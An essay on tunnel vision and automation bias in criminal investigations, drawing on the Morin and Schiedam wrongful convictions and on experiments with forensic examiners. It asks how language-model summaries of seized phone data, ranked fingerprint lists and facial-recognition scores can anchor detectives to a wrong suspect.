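# Tunnel vision and automation bias when detectives rely on machine summaries of evidence

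## What tunnel vision and automation bias are, and where a machine summary enters an investigation

Tunnel vision means settling on one suspect or theory and then selecting and interpreting evidence in light of it. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting what contradicts it. Lawyers and judges have written about tunnel vision mostly after wrongful convictions, while much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. Both problems can now arise in the same police investigation. Officers seize a suspect's phone, a language model (software that produces text, of the kind behind chatbots) condenses its contents into a machine summary, and a detective reads that summary first. The raw material is the messages, calls, images and files as extracted from the device, and a busy detective may not examine them.

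### Tunnel vision and its sources

The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, a public inquiry in Ontario, defined tunnel vision as a "single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" that unreasonably colours how people weigh incoming information and what they do about it. For example, a fixed theory affects which witnesses an officer goes back to and which message threads anyone opens.

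Christine Jessop, aged nine, disappeared from her home in October 1984, and police came to suspect Guy Paul Morin, the 25-year-old next door. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin, a laboratory analyst hastily compared a dark hair from the girl's necklace with Morin's hair while the investigators were present, and gave them a preliminary opinion that overstated the result. The officers then believed they had important evidence against him. The commissioner found that they might not have arrested Morin when they did, or at all, if they had known the limits of the comparison. Two of Christine's classmates later turned out to have hair similar to the one on the necklace. A jury acquitted Morin in 1986, a second jury convicted him after a retrial, and DNA evidence cleared him in January 1995.

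No computer was involved in this, but a detective who opens a machine summary on the first day of a case is in a similar position to those officers, with a short account of technical material and little sense of its limits.

In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) described tunnel vision as a theme in almost all of the 170-plus DNA exonerations of the preceding fifteen years, alongside more familiar causes such as mistaken eyewitnesses and false confessions. They traced it to ordinary cognition, institutional pressure, and rules that require it.

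The cognitive biases behind tunnel vision can affect people acting in good faith. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Chapter 4*, a review of tunnel vision for prosecutors, lists the biases Findley and Scott had in mind: confirmation bias, hindsight bias (the feeling of having known it all along) and outcome bias (judging a past decision by how things turned out).

Institutional pressure comes from a public that wants crimes solved quickly, from heavy caseloads, and from performance reviews that assess only whether an officer had reasonable grounds. The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin heard evidence that heavy caseloads lead officers to take shortcuts, so that they overlook crucial evidence or dismiss whatever does not fit. The same caseloads also make a summarizing tool attractive.

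Findley and Scott's examples of rules include the Reid technique, an interrogation method based on the theory that questioning can break a suspect down until he confesses, and rules of evidence that can keep proof of innocence out of a trial. A police force that required every phone examination to start with the machine summary would arguably be adding a rule of this kind.

### Four biases that are easy to confuse

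Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe what supports a view already held. According to *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an article on police investigations, an investigator under pressure usually forms a theory of guilt from the first incriminating item, then filters out contradictions and reads ambiguous behaviour as support. In Newfoundland, less than 24 hours after Catherine Carroll's body was found, the lead investigator decided that her son Gregory Parsons had killed her. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada reports an inquiry's findings that police then took his demeanour as suspicious and ignored important evidence to the contrary.

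Anchoring occurs when the first estimate or account people receive influences their later judgments, even if they had no prior belief. They start from it and usually adjust too little. The Norwegian Birgitte Tengs case is a plausible example. A psychiatrist profiled the victim's cousin as a murder suspect, and according to *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, the profile made him the prime suspect and led to his wrongful conviction. Confirmation bias presumably contributed too, and the two are hard to distinguish in real cases.

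Contextual bias is the influence of surrounding case information on how someone reads a piece of evidence. *Justice at Risk?* cites an experiment in which crime scene investigators handled the same scene differently depending on whether they had been told beforehand that it was a suicide or a violent death. The article treats contextual bias as a form of confirmation bias, which is reasonable, but the separate name is useful because a colleague can withhold information from a detective until later but can't remove a belief the detective already holds.

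The best-known criminal example of automation bias involves the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, between 1999 and 2015. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* attributes the prosecutions to miscalculations in the Horizon accounting system, which the Post Office trusted despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings. Those warnings suggest that automation bias explains only part of the affair, since an organisation can have other reasons for defending its software. A detective would make a similar mistake by reading in a summary that two men met on a Friday and treating the meeting as established, without opening the message thread in which one of them cancels.

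Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls it a fallacy that experience or good technology protects against bias, or that a person can switch it off by willpower. He also argues that bias passes from one stage of a case to the next, which matters for any text that travels with the file.

### Commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias causes commission errors, in which a person acts on incorrect output from a machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that imperfect decision aids lead to both. It also found that complacency, a drop in attention that occurs when people handle several tasks at once, affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

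In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured the two errors separately. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always right.

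The students thought the aid caught about 81 percent of events, when it actually caught 94, so blind faith doesn't explain these results very well. Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for the others. But a tool can improve average performance and still cause people to miss things they would have caught alone. In a criminal case, a better average matters little if the missed item is the evidence that points away from the suspect.

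A second experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Teaching participants about the two errors by name cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training. Telling them they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did a "Verify" prompt on the screen or a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

Omissions from a machine summary are harder to catch than false sentences. A sceptical detective can check a false sentence, and can do so quickly if it links to the underlying message. But to find a message the summary left out, someone has to read the raw material, and nothing in the summary gives them a reason to.

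The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. If Skitka's result carries over to detectives, awareness would help them catch false sentences in a summary but do little to help them notice messages it left out. The result may well not carry over, because students watching gauges are doing a quite different task from detectives reading conversations.

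### From the seized phone to the charge

An examiner first copies whatever data the extraction software can reach. Decoding software then turns the apps' databases into readable messages with senders and times. Both steps already leave data out. If the decoder does not support an app, that app's messages do not appear, and a later reader may assume there were none.

The next step is search or ranking. A phone can hold years of conversation, so software selects the items that a detective sees first, or sees at all. This is preselection, and the detective's theory can influence it through the search terms or the description of the suspected offence that somebody types in. If the terms all concern drug dealing, the results will be the messages that sound most like drug dealing, and they can then look like independent support for the theory that shaped the search.

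A language model may alter the material before anyone summarizes it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a case study of an Android phone belonging to a suspect called Heisenberg. Software exported the phone's databases to a table, and a model went through it row by row, extracting names, phone numbers, email addresses and times. The model also corrected inconsistencies and "obfuscations", while an identifier tied each row to the original data. The identifier matters because the model is interpreting the evidence when it decides that an odd word is a misspelling or a code for something else, and nobody can dispute that interpretation without being able to check the original.

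The model then writes the summary. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had three models write reports on two controlled cases and split the six reports into 612 claims. Human-reviewed reference material supported 424 of the claims and contradicted four, but it offered no support for 163, more than a quarter. In the case that used a public Android dataset, all three models recovered all 27 facts on the researchers' list. The models differed widely in their citations. Gemini supplied valid ones for 168 of the 189 claims that required them, while Llama did so for none of its 135.

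On that test, the models left out none of the listed facts, and the problems were in what they added. This doesn't show that omissions are rare. A real phone is a much harder test than a list of 27 agreed facts, because no one has written down in advance which messages matter.

Dror recommends that jurors hear an audio recording before they see its transcript, because the transcript primes them to hear particular words. A machine summary of messages can prime a detective in much the same way. A detective who has just read that the suspect "threatened" someone will probably look for a threat in the thread, and may read ambiguous banter as one.

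People make all the choices from here on, but software has helped to set their starting point. The detective chooses which lines of enquiry to follow, and each one leaves less time for the others. The interview comes next, and *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* lists undue weight on first impressions and an unfounded presumption of guilt among the things that close an interviewer's mind. Interviews also create new evidence. If a question relies on a false sentence in the summary, an innocent suspect may well give a confused answer, which can look evasive.

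Finally, a prosecutor, or in some places the police, decides whether to charge. Prosecutors may see only part of the investigative file, and so only part of the evidence pointing to other suspects, a problem that Findley and Scott identified long before language models. A prosecutor who works from a police report that draws on a machine summary is two steps removed from the original messages. But reports that officers write without machine help "are not objective records" either, according to *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*.

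### Why the mistakes rarely come to light

In Skitka's simulator, the experimenters could tell when someone missed an event because they knew what every gauge had shown. Criminal justice has no equivalent record to check decisions against. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only criterion for assessing the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. They add that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, so a court would probably have to rely on experts looking at indirect signs, such as time stamps showing how long a person spent on a decision.

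Trials test evidence partly by how well it fits together. *Scientific Thinking About Legal Truth* describes fact-finders who judge testimony by how valid it seems to them and become more confident when the evidence as a whole is coherent. But coherence is a poor safeguard if one summary shaped the enquiries, the interview questions and the police report, since these will tend to agree whether or not the summary was right.

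The DNA test that cleared Morin did not rely on anyone's reading of the evidence, but it still took ten years. A case that depends on what messages mean will often have no biological evidence to settle it. The defence may find the missing thread if it has access to the full extraction and time to read it. Otherwise, an omission error can lead to a conviction that looks sound.

Researchers therefore learn about these errors mostly from staged tasks with a known answer, and from the few real cases in which the truth came out. They do not yet seem to have tested detectives working a case from language-model summaries of seized messages, so the evidence has to come from related work, such as studies of forensic examiners and doctors. That evidence bears on whether a summary anchors the detective to a theory, whether it reduces how much of the raw material the detective reads, and whether blind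 review or sequential unmasking can help. In blind review, someone who knows neither the theory nor the summary reviews the messages. In sequential unmasking, the detective judges the messages and records that judgment before seeing the summary. Both procedures take up reading time that police hope to save by using summaries.

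## How the Schiedam park murder inquiry held to a wrong theory

In 2000 Dutch police investigated a murder in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and built a case against an innocent man. They had no machine summaries of the evidence, and the case is a useful baseline because much of the evidence against their theory was in their own files, and several investigators had noticed that it did not fit. Posthumus (2005), who evaluated the inquiry for the heads of the Dutch prosecution service, could read the internal journals, tip forms and witness statements that never reached the court and compare them with the documents that did.

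### From witness to suspect

Shortly after 18:00 on 22 June 2000, an injured eleven-year-old boy, Maikel, came out of the bushes in the Beatrixpark and called for help to a man on a bridge. The man hailed a passing cyclist, Kees B., who was on his way from work to his mother's house, and Kees B. rang the emergency number at 18:08. Maikel's ten-year-old friend Nienke lay dead in the bushes. Maikel told police that a man had seized and attacked them at about 17:15, and that he had survived by pretending to be dead. He described the attacker as a young white man with a very pale face and many spots.

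Police received about 620 tips, interviewed almost 370 witnesses and listed 547 potential suspects. Several witnesses had seen a strikingly pale man on a bench in the park that afternoon. In the first week, three tips named Wik H., the man a court eventually convicted. The team gave him medium priority and opened a thin file, but Posthumus found no sign that anyone investigated him.

Before the team suspected Kees B., it had another wrong theory. Influenced by an outside expert, the prosecutors and team leaders seriously considered whether Maikel had taken part in the crime, and officers questioned him harshly on 7 and 12 July. They got nothing from it, and the suspicion faded in August. Posthumus thought it still did lasting damage, because it was one reason investigators did not take Maikel seriously as a witness. When his account later contradicted the case against Kees B., they explained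 it away.

Kees B. was only a witness until July. On 12 July, a boy in the nearby town of Vlaardingen recognised him as the man who had made indecent proposals to him a year earlier. The boy's father, a police officer, had a police system checked, learned that Kees B. figured in the murder inquiry, and told the team. Five days later Kees B. told detectives that he approached children sexually. His bicycle also looked like one that three witnesses had seen lying near the crime scene. These were good reasons to look at him closely, but only the bicycle was evidence that he was in the park at the time of the attack.

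Police arrested Kees B. on 5 September. The team leaders and the lead prosecutor later told Posthumus that they had not regarded him as *the* suspect at that point and had meant to question him to see whether they could rule him out. According to *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, the police soon focused on him, but Posthumus's chronology has more than ten weeks of broad investigation before the arrest. The police became fixed on their theory because of his confession, not their first impression of him.

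### The confession and what contradicted it

Detectives questioned Kees B. for about eight hours on both 6 and 7 September. His lawyer asked to attend the weekend interviews, but the prosecutor refused. On Saturday the 9th, Kees B. first said he had come across the children already lying in the bushes. Late that evening he said he had killed Nienke and attacked Maikel. He retracted this confession on Sunday morning, but the detectives made no official record of the retraction. That afternoon he confessed again, with a different account of how he had done it. On Monday the 11th he told a trainee prosecutor that he stood by his confession. In the video-recorded interviews that followed, he consistently denied any part in the crime, though he still admitted he had cycled round the park looking for a child to approach sexually.

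The team knew he was suggestible. The trainee prosecutor recalled the police saying that they had to be careful with him because he might confess if they handled him too roughly. No video of that weekend exists, so nobody can fully reconstruct what happened. Posthumus concluded that the detectives had not applied pressure that would have been unacceptable towards an ordinary suspect. But he criticised police and prosecutors for failing to act on the possibility that a person can confess falsely without such pressure.

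Some of the problems with the confession were obvious. Kees B. looked nothing like the man Maikel had described. The two had seen each other on the bridge just after the attack, and Maikel had not pointed him out. Nobody found any trace of Kees B. at the scene or on Nienke's body, although the killer had touched both children.

The timing also counted against the police theory. Kees B.'s colleagues said that they normally finished at 17:30 and thought they had worked past that on the day. If Maikel's times were right, Kees B. could not have done it. Police seized tachograph discs, which record a vehicle's driving times, from two delivery vans that had called at his workplace that afternoon. The discs could have helped to show when he left, but their clocks disagreed, and police did little to find out how reliable either was. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* presents the tachograph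 data as confirming that Kees B. could not have arrived in time. Posthumus's account does not support a claim that strong, but the timing as a whole still counted heavily in Kees B.'s favour. The head of the investigation admitted to Posthumus that the team never got its timeline to work.

One witness had cycled past the bushes and heard a muffled cry. Investigators first placed the cry at about 17:41, and later at about 17:55. A second cyclist's statement made the earlier time more plausible, but that time was hard to reconcile with Kees B. as the killer. The investigators left this statement out of the court file.

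After the confession, the head of the investigation cut the team to eight permanent members and four occasional ones. Detectives stopped work on the files of other potential suspects, including high-priority ones, and set aside unchecked tips. In January 2001 the Netherlands Forensic Institute proposed taking DNA samples from more people in Nienke's circle, but the team declined because its suspect had confessed. The leaders had also discussed an outside review of the inquiry but dropped the idea once they had arrested him.

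The failure to look into other suspects was partly deliberate. The head of the investigation and the lead prosecutor believed outsiders might take such a search as a sign that they doubted Kees B.'s guilt. But Posthumus thought that a serious search for alternatives would have strengthened the case against Kees B. if it had turned up nothing.

He also thought that a shortage of time and staff had probably played no part. The inquiry had high priority, and almost nobody pressed for officers to return to their normal duties. Detectives could have tested the confession, but nobody told them to. So tunnel vision can occur without the heavy caseloads that the Morin inquiry in Ontario blamed for shortcuts, and giving detectives more time won't by itself lead them to spend it on other theories.

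### A written summary that leaned one way

The police file for the court opened with a narrative report, which summarized the investigation and the witness statements. In Dutch practice this is often the first document anyone reads in a criminal case. Posthumus compared its summaries with the full statements and found discrepancies about the bicycle, all of them to Kees B.'s disadvantage.

After looking at photographs of Kees B.'s bicycle, one witness said that it closely resembled the one he had seen, but that he thought it was a different bicycle because the lock was definitely different. The narrative reported only the resemblance and stated that the bicycle the witness had seen was very probably Kees B.'s. It ended with nineteen points against him and included nothing that could suggest he was innocent.

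The narrative left out other material altogether. It did not mention that in July Maikel had seen a man on a tram and said he was 90 percent sure it was the attacker, or that officers had spent about two weeks running checks along the tram line. Kees B. had said that he saw a Turkish man with children in the park, but the team left out statements from five people who had seen one or two such men at around the right time.

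Posthumus did not think anyone had done this in bad faith. The people who compiled the file were convinced that Kees B. was guilty, so they did not see why the other material mattered.

The full statements about the bicycle were in the file, so a judge or defence lawyer could have caught the distortions by comparing the two versions. Here too, in a summary written by people, that comparison could expose false sentences but not omissions, such as the tram sighting and the missing witnesses. Posthumus also warned about a second document, an "evidence guide" that two police analysts had prepared for the prosecutors. He said that someone using such a guide may concentrate on it, stop looking at the underlying documents and stop thinking for himself. The prosecutors did not use this one, so his warning is a judgment about such guides and not a finding about what went wrong in Schiedam.

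### Conviction, exoneration and reform

The Rotterdam court convicted Kees B. on 29 May 2001, and the appeal court in The Hague convicted him again on 8 March 2002. Both courts gave heavy weight to his confessions. Before the appeal, the appeal prosecutor drew up a long list of questions and oddities in the case, and Posthumus credited her as the first person to view it demonstrably critically. But given that list, he found the position she took in her closing speech hard to understand. He suspected that the gravity of the crime had counted for more than the benefit of the doubt.

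Kees B. later asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case. According to Merckelbach, Aben and colleagues in *Mag het ook een onsje meer zijn?*, the application drew on the work of the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen and argued that the confessions were false. The court rejected it in September 2004, a month after Wik H. had spoken about his own involvement. Further investigation produced evidence against Wik H., including DNA evidence obtained with methods that had improved since 2000, and a court convicted him in April 2005. Kees B. had been released in December 2004. In the debate on Posthumus's findings, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, said that Kees B. had spent more than four years in a cell.

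Posthumus recommended that police and prosecutors organise contradiction (*tegenspraak*) in the most serious cases. He thought it mattered most once police have identified a suspect and are preparing the case for trial. He also wanted outside experts to question the evidence where guilt was not clear-cut, police to video-record suspect interviews in large inquiries, and teams to record the lines of enquiry they decide not to pursue, so that somebody can return to them. A national framework for large investigations had already introduced peer review and interim reports in January 2004. A committee to re-examine closed criminal cases followed. *De CEAS aan het werk* (de Ridder, Klein Haarhuis and de Jongste, 2008), a government-commissioned study of the committee's work, opens with the Schiedam murder.

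In *Tegenspraak* as Dutch police now practise it, an investigator from outside the team acts as an organised contradictor and checks whether the evidence supports the team's theories and decisions, whether the team has identified and followed up other lines of enquiry, and whether it had good reasons for rejecting theories. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* cites research by Salet (2015) suggesting that the procedure can encourage critical thinking, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team leader is to criticism. This dependence is a serious weakness, because in Schiedam the leaders were the people most convinced. The deputy head of the investigation had doubts and tried to widen the inquiry, with little effect, but he never openly said that he doubted Kees B.'s guilt, whereas a contradictor is appointed to raise such doubts.

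In response to the case, the Dutch police also adopted the Scenario Reconstruction Method, which changes how the team itself works. Investigators first ask what happened and leave aside who did it. They build several scenarios from the available evidence and treat the people involved as persons of interest, without yet forming a theory of anyone's guilt. Then they try to falsify each scenario by looking for evidence that fits one and rules out another. In Schiedam, the team could have used the time of the muffled cry as such a test.

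### An experiment with the Schiedam evidence

In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Sarah Lenz and three colleagues tested the two main ideas behind the method. They gave 293 current and future German police officers, recruited mostly through a police academy, a shortened version of the Schiedam case with the names changed. In this version the suspect had offered a boy money for sex in the same park weeks earlier, which ties him more closely to the scene than the Vlaardingen incident did. He had also confessed. The surviving boy was under suspicion too, as in the real case.

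The researchers varied two instructions independently in a 2 × 2 design, which gave four groups. For the first instruction, on focus, half of the participants named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against him, while the other half outlined two scenarios. Everyone then received exonerating evidence. The crime had taken place between 17:15 and 17:34, and the suspect could not have reached the park before 17:27. That left him at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, commit the crime and get away. For the second instruction, on strategy, participants listed either how this evidence supported their first answer or how it contradicted it. Finally, they proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100.

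The instructions made no difference to the guilt ratings.

| First task | Asked how the new evidence supported their answer | Asked how it contradicted their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name a suspect | 41.98 | 43.97 |
| Outline two scenarios | 44.32 | 44.70 |

The group whose approach was most like the Scenario Reconstruction Method (bottom right) gave the innocent man the highest average, but the differences are far too small to mean anything. The researchers compared five statistical models and gave each a probability of 0.2 before looking at the data. Afterwards, the null model, in which neither instruction matters, had a probability of 0.752. The next most probable model, in which only the focus matters, had a probability of 0.118.

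A rating of 44 is less clearly a sign of bias. These participants had read that the man confessed, and the new evidence made his guilt very unlikely but not impossible. In a pilot study, 36 people recruited online gave him an average rating of 51 after reading only the incriminating first part. The near-alibi therefore seems to have lowered ratings by only about seven points, though the comparison is loose because the pilot participants weren't police recruits.

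The pilot also suggests that the case did not create much bias. Participants rated the suspect well above the boy, who averaged 24, but not reliably above an unknown third person, who averaged 41. Of the 159 people in the main study who clearly named a likely culprit in the first task, more named the boy than the suspect. Instructions can't remove a bias that people don't have, so the null result is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. The researchers also tested two brief instructions in an online exercise, whereas the real method takes a team through several stages of an investigation.

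The proposed next steps did change. Participants who had outlined scenarios proposed more steps aimed at the evidence in general and fewer aimed at a particular person. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that would test an assumption. Each instruction also seemed to improve the other outcome, which would suggest that participants were not just repeating what the researchers had told them. This would matter in practice because the Schiedam team went wrong largely because of the steps it stopped taking after the confession.

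I would not put much weight on this result, however, if two people cannot agree on which steps count as better.

A second coder checked a random fifth of the answers and agreed with the first on only 51 percent of the ratings for focus and 56 percent of those for strategy. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.34 for focus and 0.36 for strategy. The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the 237 participants who had followed both instructions properly (a per-protocol analysis). Both main effects disappeared in this group, where they should be at least as clear if the instructions work, and the researchers report that only one of the cross-over effects remained. Participants never learned what their proposed steps would have turned up, so the experiment can't show whether better steps would have led them to the right man.

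Participants with a current or past affiliation to the criminal investigation office, which handles serious crime, rated the innocent man about nine points guiltier than the others did, with a 95 percent credible interval from roughly 4 to 14. The researchers suggest that professional norms or repeated exposure to serious cases may reinforce biased reasoning. However, the analysis was exploratory. Years of practical police work also made no credible difference, which fits poorly with the exposure explanation. People who choose detective work may simply differ from those who don't. The sample was also young, averaging 25 years of age and three years of experience, and 71 percent were still in initial or continuing training, so it offers little evidence about veteran detectives.

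### What instructions have achieved in other experiments

*What happened and what proves you wrong?* summarizes mixed results from earlier experiments. O'Brien (2009) found that confirmation bias fell when participants were explicitly told to falsify their initial hypothesis, but not when they were only asked to generate alternatives. This makes sense, because a detective can list other suspects and still believe the first one did it, whereas looking for reasons the first theory is wrong at least requires going back to the evidence for it.

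Rassin (2018) reduced bias with a pen-and-paper tool for weighing evidence, but Niccolson and Rassin (2024) did not replicate the effect in a study of police officers and confession evidence. That is discouraging, given the role of the confession in the Schiedam case. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from considering alternative scenarios when people judged the reliability of a victim's statement, but their materials, like those based on the Schiedam case, may not have induced any bias to correct.

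Maegherman and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a murder defendant was guilty, and either to justify their decision, explain it or try to falsify it. The three groups did not differ in how guilty they thought the defendant was. But participants who explained or tried to falsify their decision considered exonerating evidence more, and those who considered it more were more likely to acquit.

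This and the German results suggest that instructions can sometimes change which evidence people consider, or what they propose to do next, more easily than they can change a verdict. The appeal prosecutor in the Schiedam case similarly wrote out her doubts and then set them aside. Warnings alone do even less. A 2022 review by Neal and colleagues concluded that raising awareness of confirmation bias is not enough to reduce it. A police force that told its detectives to read a machine summary critically would therefore have little reason to expect them to reach different conclusions about a suspect.

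Timing may explain some of the failures. In the German experiment, participants read the incriminating story before they received either instruction, and the researchers suggest giving such instructions before people see any case material. A police force could instead change the order in which detectives receive the information.

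## Forensic examiners given case stories and machine scores

Changing the order of information is worthwhile only if what people learn first affects how they handle later evidence. Forensic examiners are good subjects for testing this because researchers can give many of them the same fingerprint or hard drive and vary the accompanying information. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias.

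In one early experiment, fingerprint examiners received prints they had judged before, this time with a claim that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Comparing two prints is very different from reading the contents of a phone, but a later experiment came closer to that task by giving examiners a whole disk to search.

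### One disk image and four stories

Nina Sunde, a lecturer at the Norwegian Police University College, and Itiel Dror ran this experiment and published it in 2021 as *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*. They recruited 53 digital forensic examiners, who recover and interpret data from seized devices. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* lists their countries as Canada, Denmark, Finland, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most came from Norway, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*.

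Everyone received the same three-gigabyte disk image, a copy of the contents of an ordinary work computer, and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. They worked alone and had four to five hours to analyse the image and write a report. The control group learned nothing else about the case, while each of the other three groups also received a story about the suspect:

- **Strong guilt:** she had confessed.
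- **Weak guilt:** she had sided with the workers in a wage conflict, which suggested a motive but proved nothing.
- **Innocence:** the police thought someone had framed her, as Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* describes it.

Sunde and Dror tested whether the story changed what examiners observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded, and whether examiners with the same story agreed with one another. To measure observation, they picked 11 traces in the image, including emails, documents and chats. Finding them took only basic skills, but nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 66 percent of the examiners found five to eight traces, 26 percent found one to four, and 8 percent found eight to ten (the published bands overlap at eight).

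The innocence group found the fewest traces and the weak-guilt group the most. The group that knew of the confession found about as many as the control group, so the most damning story seems to have made little difference. Perhaps a leak scenario already leads examiners to expect to find something, and a possible motive gives them more to look into, while a confession makes the case seem settled. In Schiedam, the confession led the team to stop looking. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and its 53 participants, if split equally among the four conditions, made only about 13 per group.

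The innocence result is more useful here. Examiners who had heard that the suspect was probably innocent found less, even though they had the whole disk and hours to search it. A machine summary that lists nothing of interest on a phone could plausibly have the same effect on a detective who still searches the phone. But we can't tell from the total counts whether a story of guilt makes people miss exonerating evidence in particular, which is the main danger in tunnel vision.

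Sunde later discussed the study in Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*. Many of the examiners said they had worked from hypotheses to stay objective, but the vast majority had done this only in their heads. Since the results still indicated bias, she thinks it plausible that merely thinking about hypotheses does not help. This is consistent with the weak effects of brief instructions on the German police officers who read the Schiedam case.

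### How little the examiners agreed

Examiners who had the same disk and the same case story still found different things. Sunde and Dror measured agreement with a coefficient on which 0.80 or higher counts as strong and below 0.667 as inadequate. The highest scores were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group, both for agreement on which traces the examiners observed. Bastian reports low consistency in interpretations and conclusions too.

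This disagreement weakens the main finding somewhat. If examiners who all have the same story differ this much, a few unusually thorough people could shift the average of a group of 13. The order of the groups makes sense, but it needs a larger replication, and recruiting is hard. Sunde told Forensic Focus that 65 people agreed to take part and 53 finished.

Barbara Guttman and colleagues ran a separate black box study, which measured whether examiners got the right answers without examining how they reached them, and 102 people completed the test. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* reports that, of the background factors studied, only completing a certification programme correlated with better scores; education and work experience did not.

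It would be unfair to compare a machine summary with a detective who finds everything, because each of the 53 specialists missed at least one of 11 fairly simple traces.

A tool that gave every detective the same selection of messages would probably improve agreement, but as Sunde and Dror warn, consistency does not imply accuracy. When examiners miss different traces, a second examiner may find what the first one missed. If both start from the same machine selection, they may well miss the same message.

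The defence may not be able to fill the gap either. Sunde told Forensic Focus that in her jurisdiction the police examine devices on behalf of both sides and would not disclose the disk image to the defence. She would like examiners to keep detailed notes as they work, so that a defence lawyer can at least see whether anyone looked into the points the defendant raised.

### Which fingerprint comes first on the list

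Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer-selected candidates for much longer than detectives have worked with language models. An examiner enters an unknown print into the Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a list of known prints ranked by similarity. The examiner then decides which, if any, comes from the same finger. This is difficult because a large database often contains close non-matches, which are very similar prints from other people.

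In 2012, Dror and three colleagues tested how the ranking of AFIS search results affects examiners. They ran searches, shuffled the results and gave them to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

The false matches are commission errors. The shift in attention could also cause omission errors if an examiner only glances at the correct print lower down the list. Examiners can do this without believing that the machine is always right, because it makes sense to look more carefully at the first print than the tenth when the ranking is good. Some examiners have since proposed that laboratories remove the scores and shuffle the list before anyone compares the prints.

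### Random scores and random histories in a face search

Facial recognition searches work in much the same way. Police submit a probe, an image of an unknown person that often comes from a surveillance camera, and the software returns candidates from a database. A person then decides whether any candidate matches the probe. Many systems also display a confidence score and any biographical details they hold for each candidate, including earlier arrests or convictions. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of randomizing this extra information.

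The researchers recruited 156 adults in the United States through an online platform and excluded seven who had guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 149. Each participant acted as a facial examiner in two searches. Each search showed three candidates beside one probe for as long as the participant wanted. Participants rated each candidate's likeness to the probe from 1 to 7, then picked the perpetrator or answered "none of them".

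The probes were surveillance images from real investigations. The researchers searched the internet for people who looked similar and, for each probe, kept the three candidates that 91 students rated most similar. All six candidates were presumably innocent, so every identification was an error.

In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes and was recently paroled, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and the histories at random.

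| Information shown with the face | Mean likeness (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but had no effect on whom they picked. The histories did affect whom they picked. About half of those who picked someone chose the man with convictions, compared with the third expected by chance. The histories' overall effect on similarity ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), although participants rated the man with convictions as more similar than the man from the Coast Guard.

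In the score task, 74 percent of participants identified one of the innocent candidates as the perpetrator, and in the history task 57 percent did. These figures do not measure bias, because no group saw the faces without scores or histories, and some people would have picked a wrong face anyway. The difference between the tasks may also come from the photographs, since the students in the pilot had rated the candidates in the score task as somewhat more similar to their probe.

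Another weakness of the score task is that some of the difference in likeness ratings could come from position, as in the fingerprint lists. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84.

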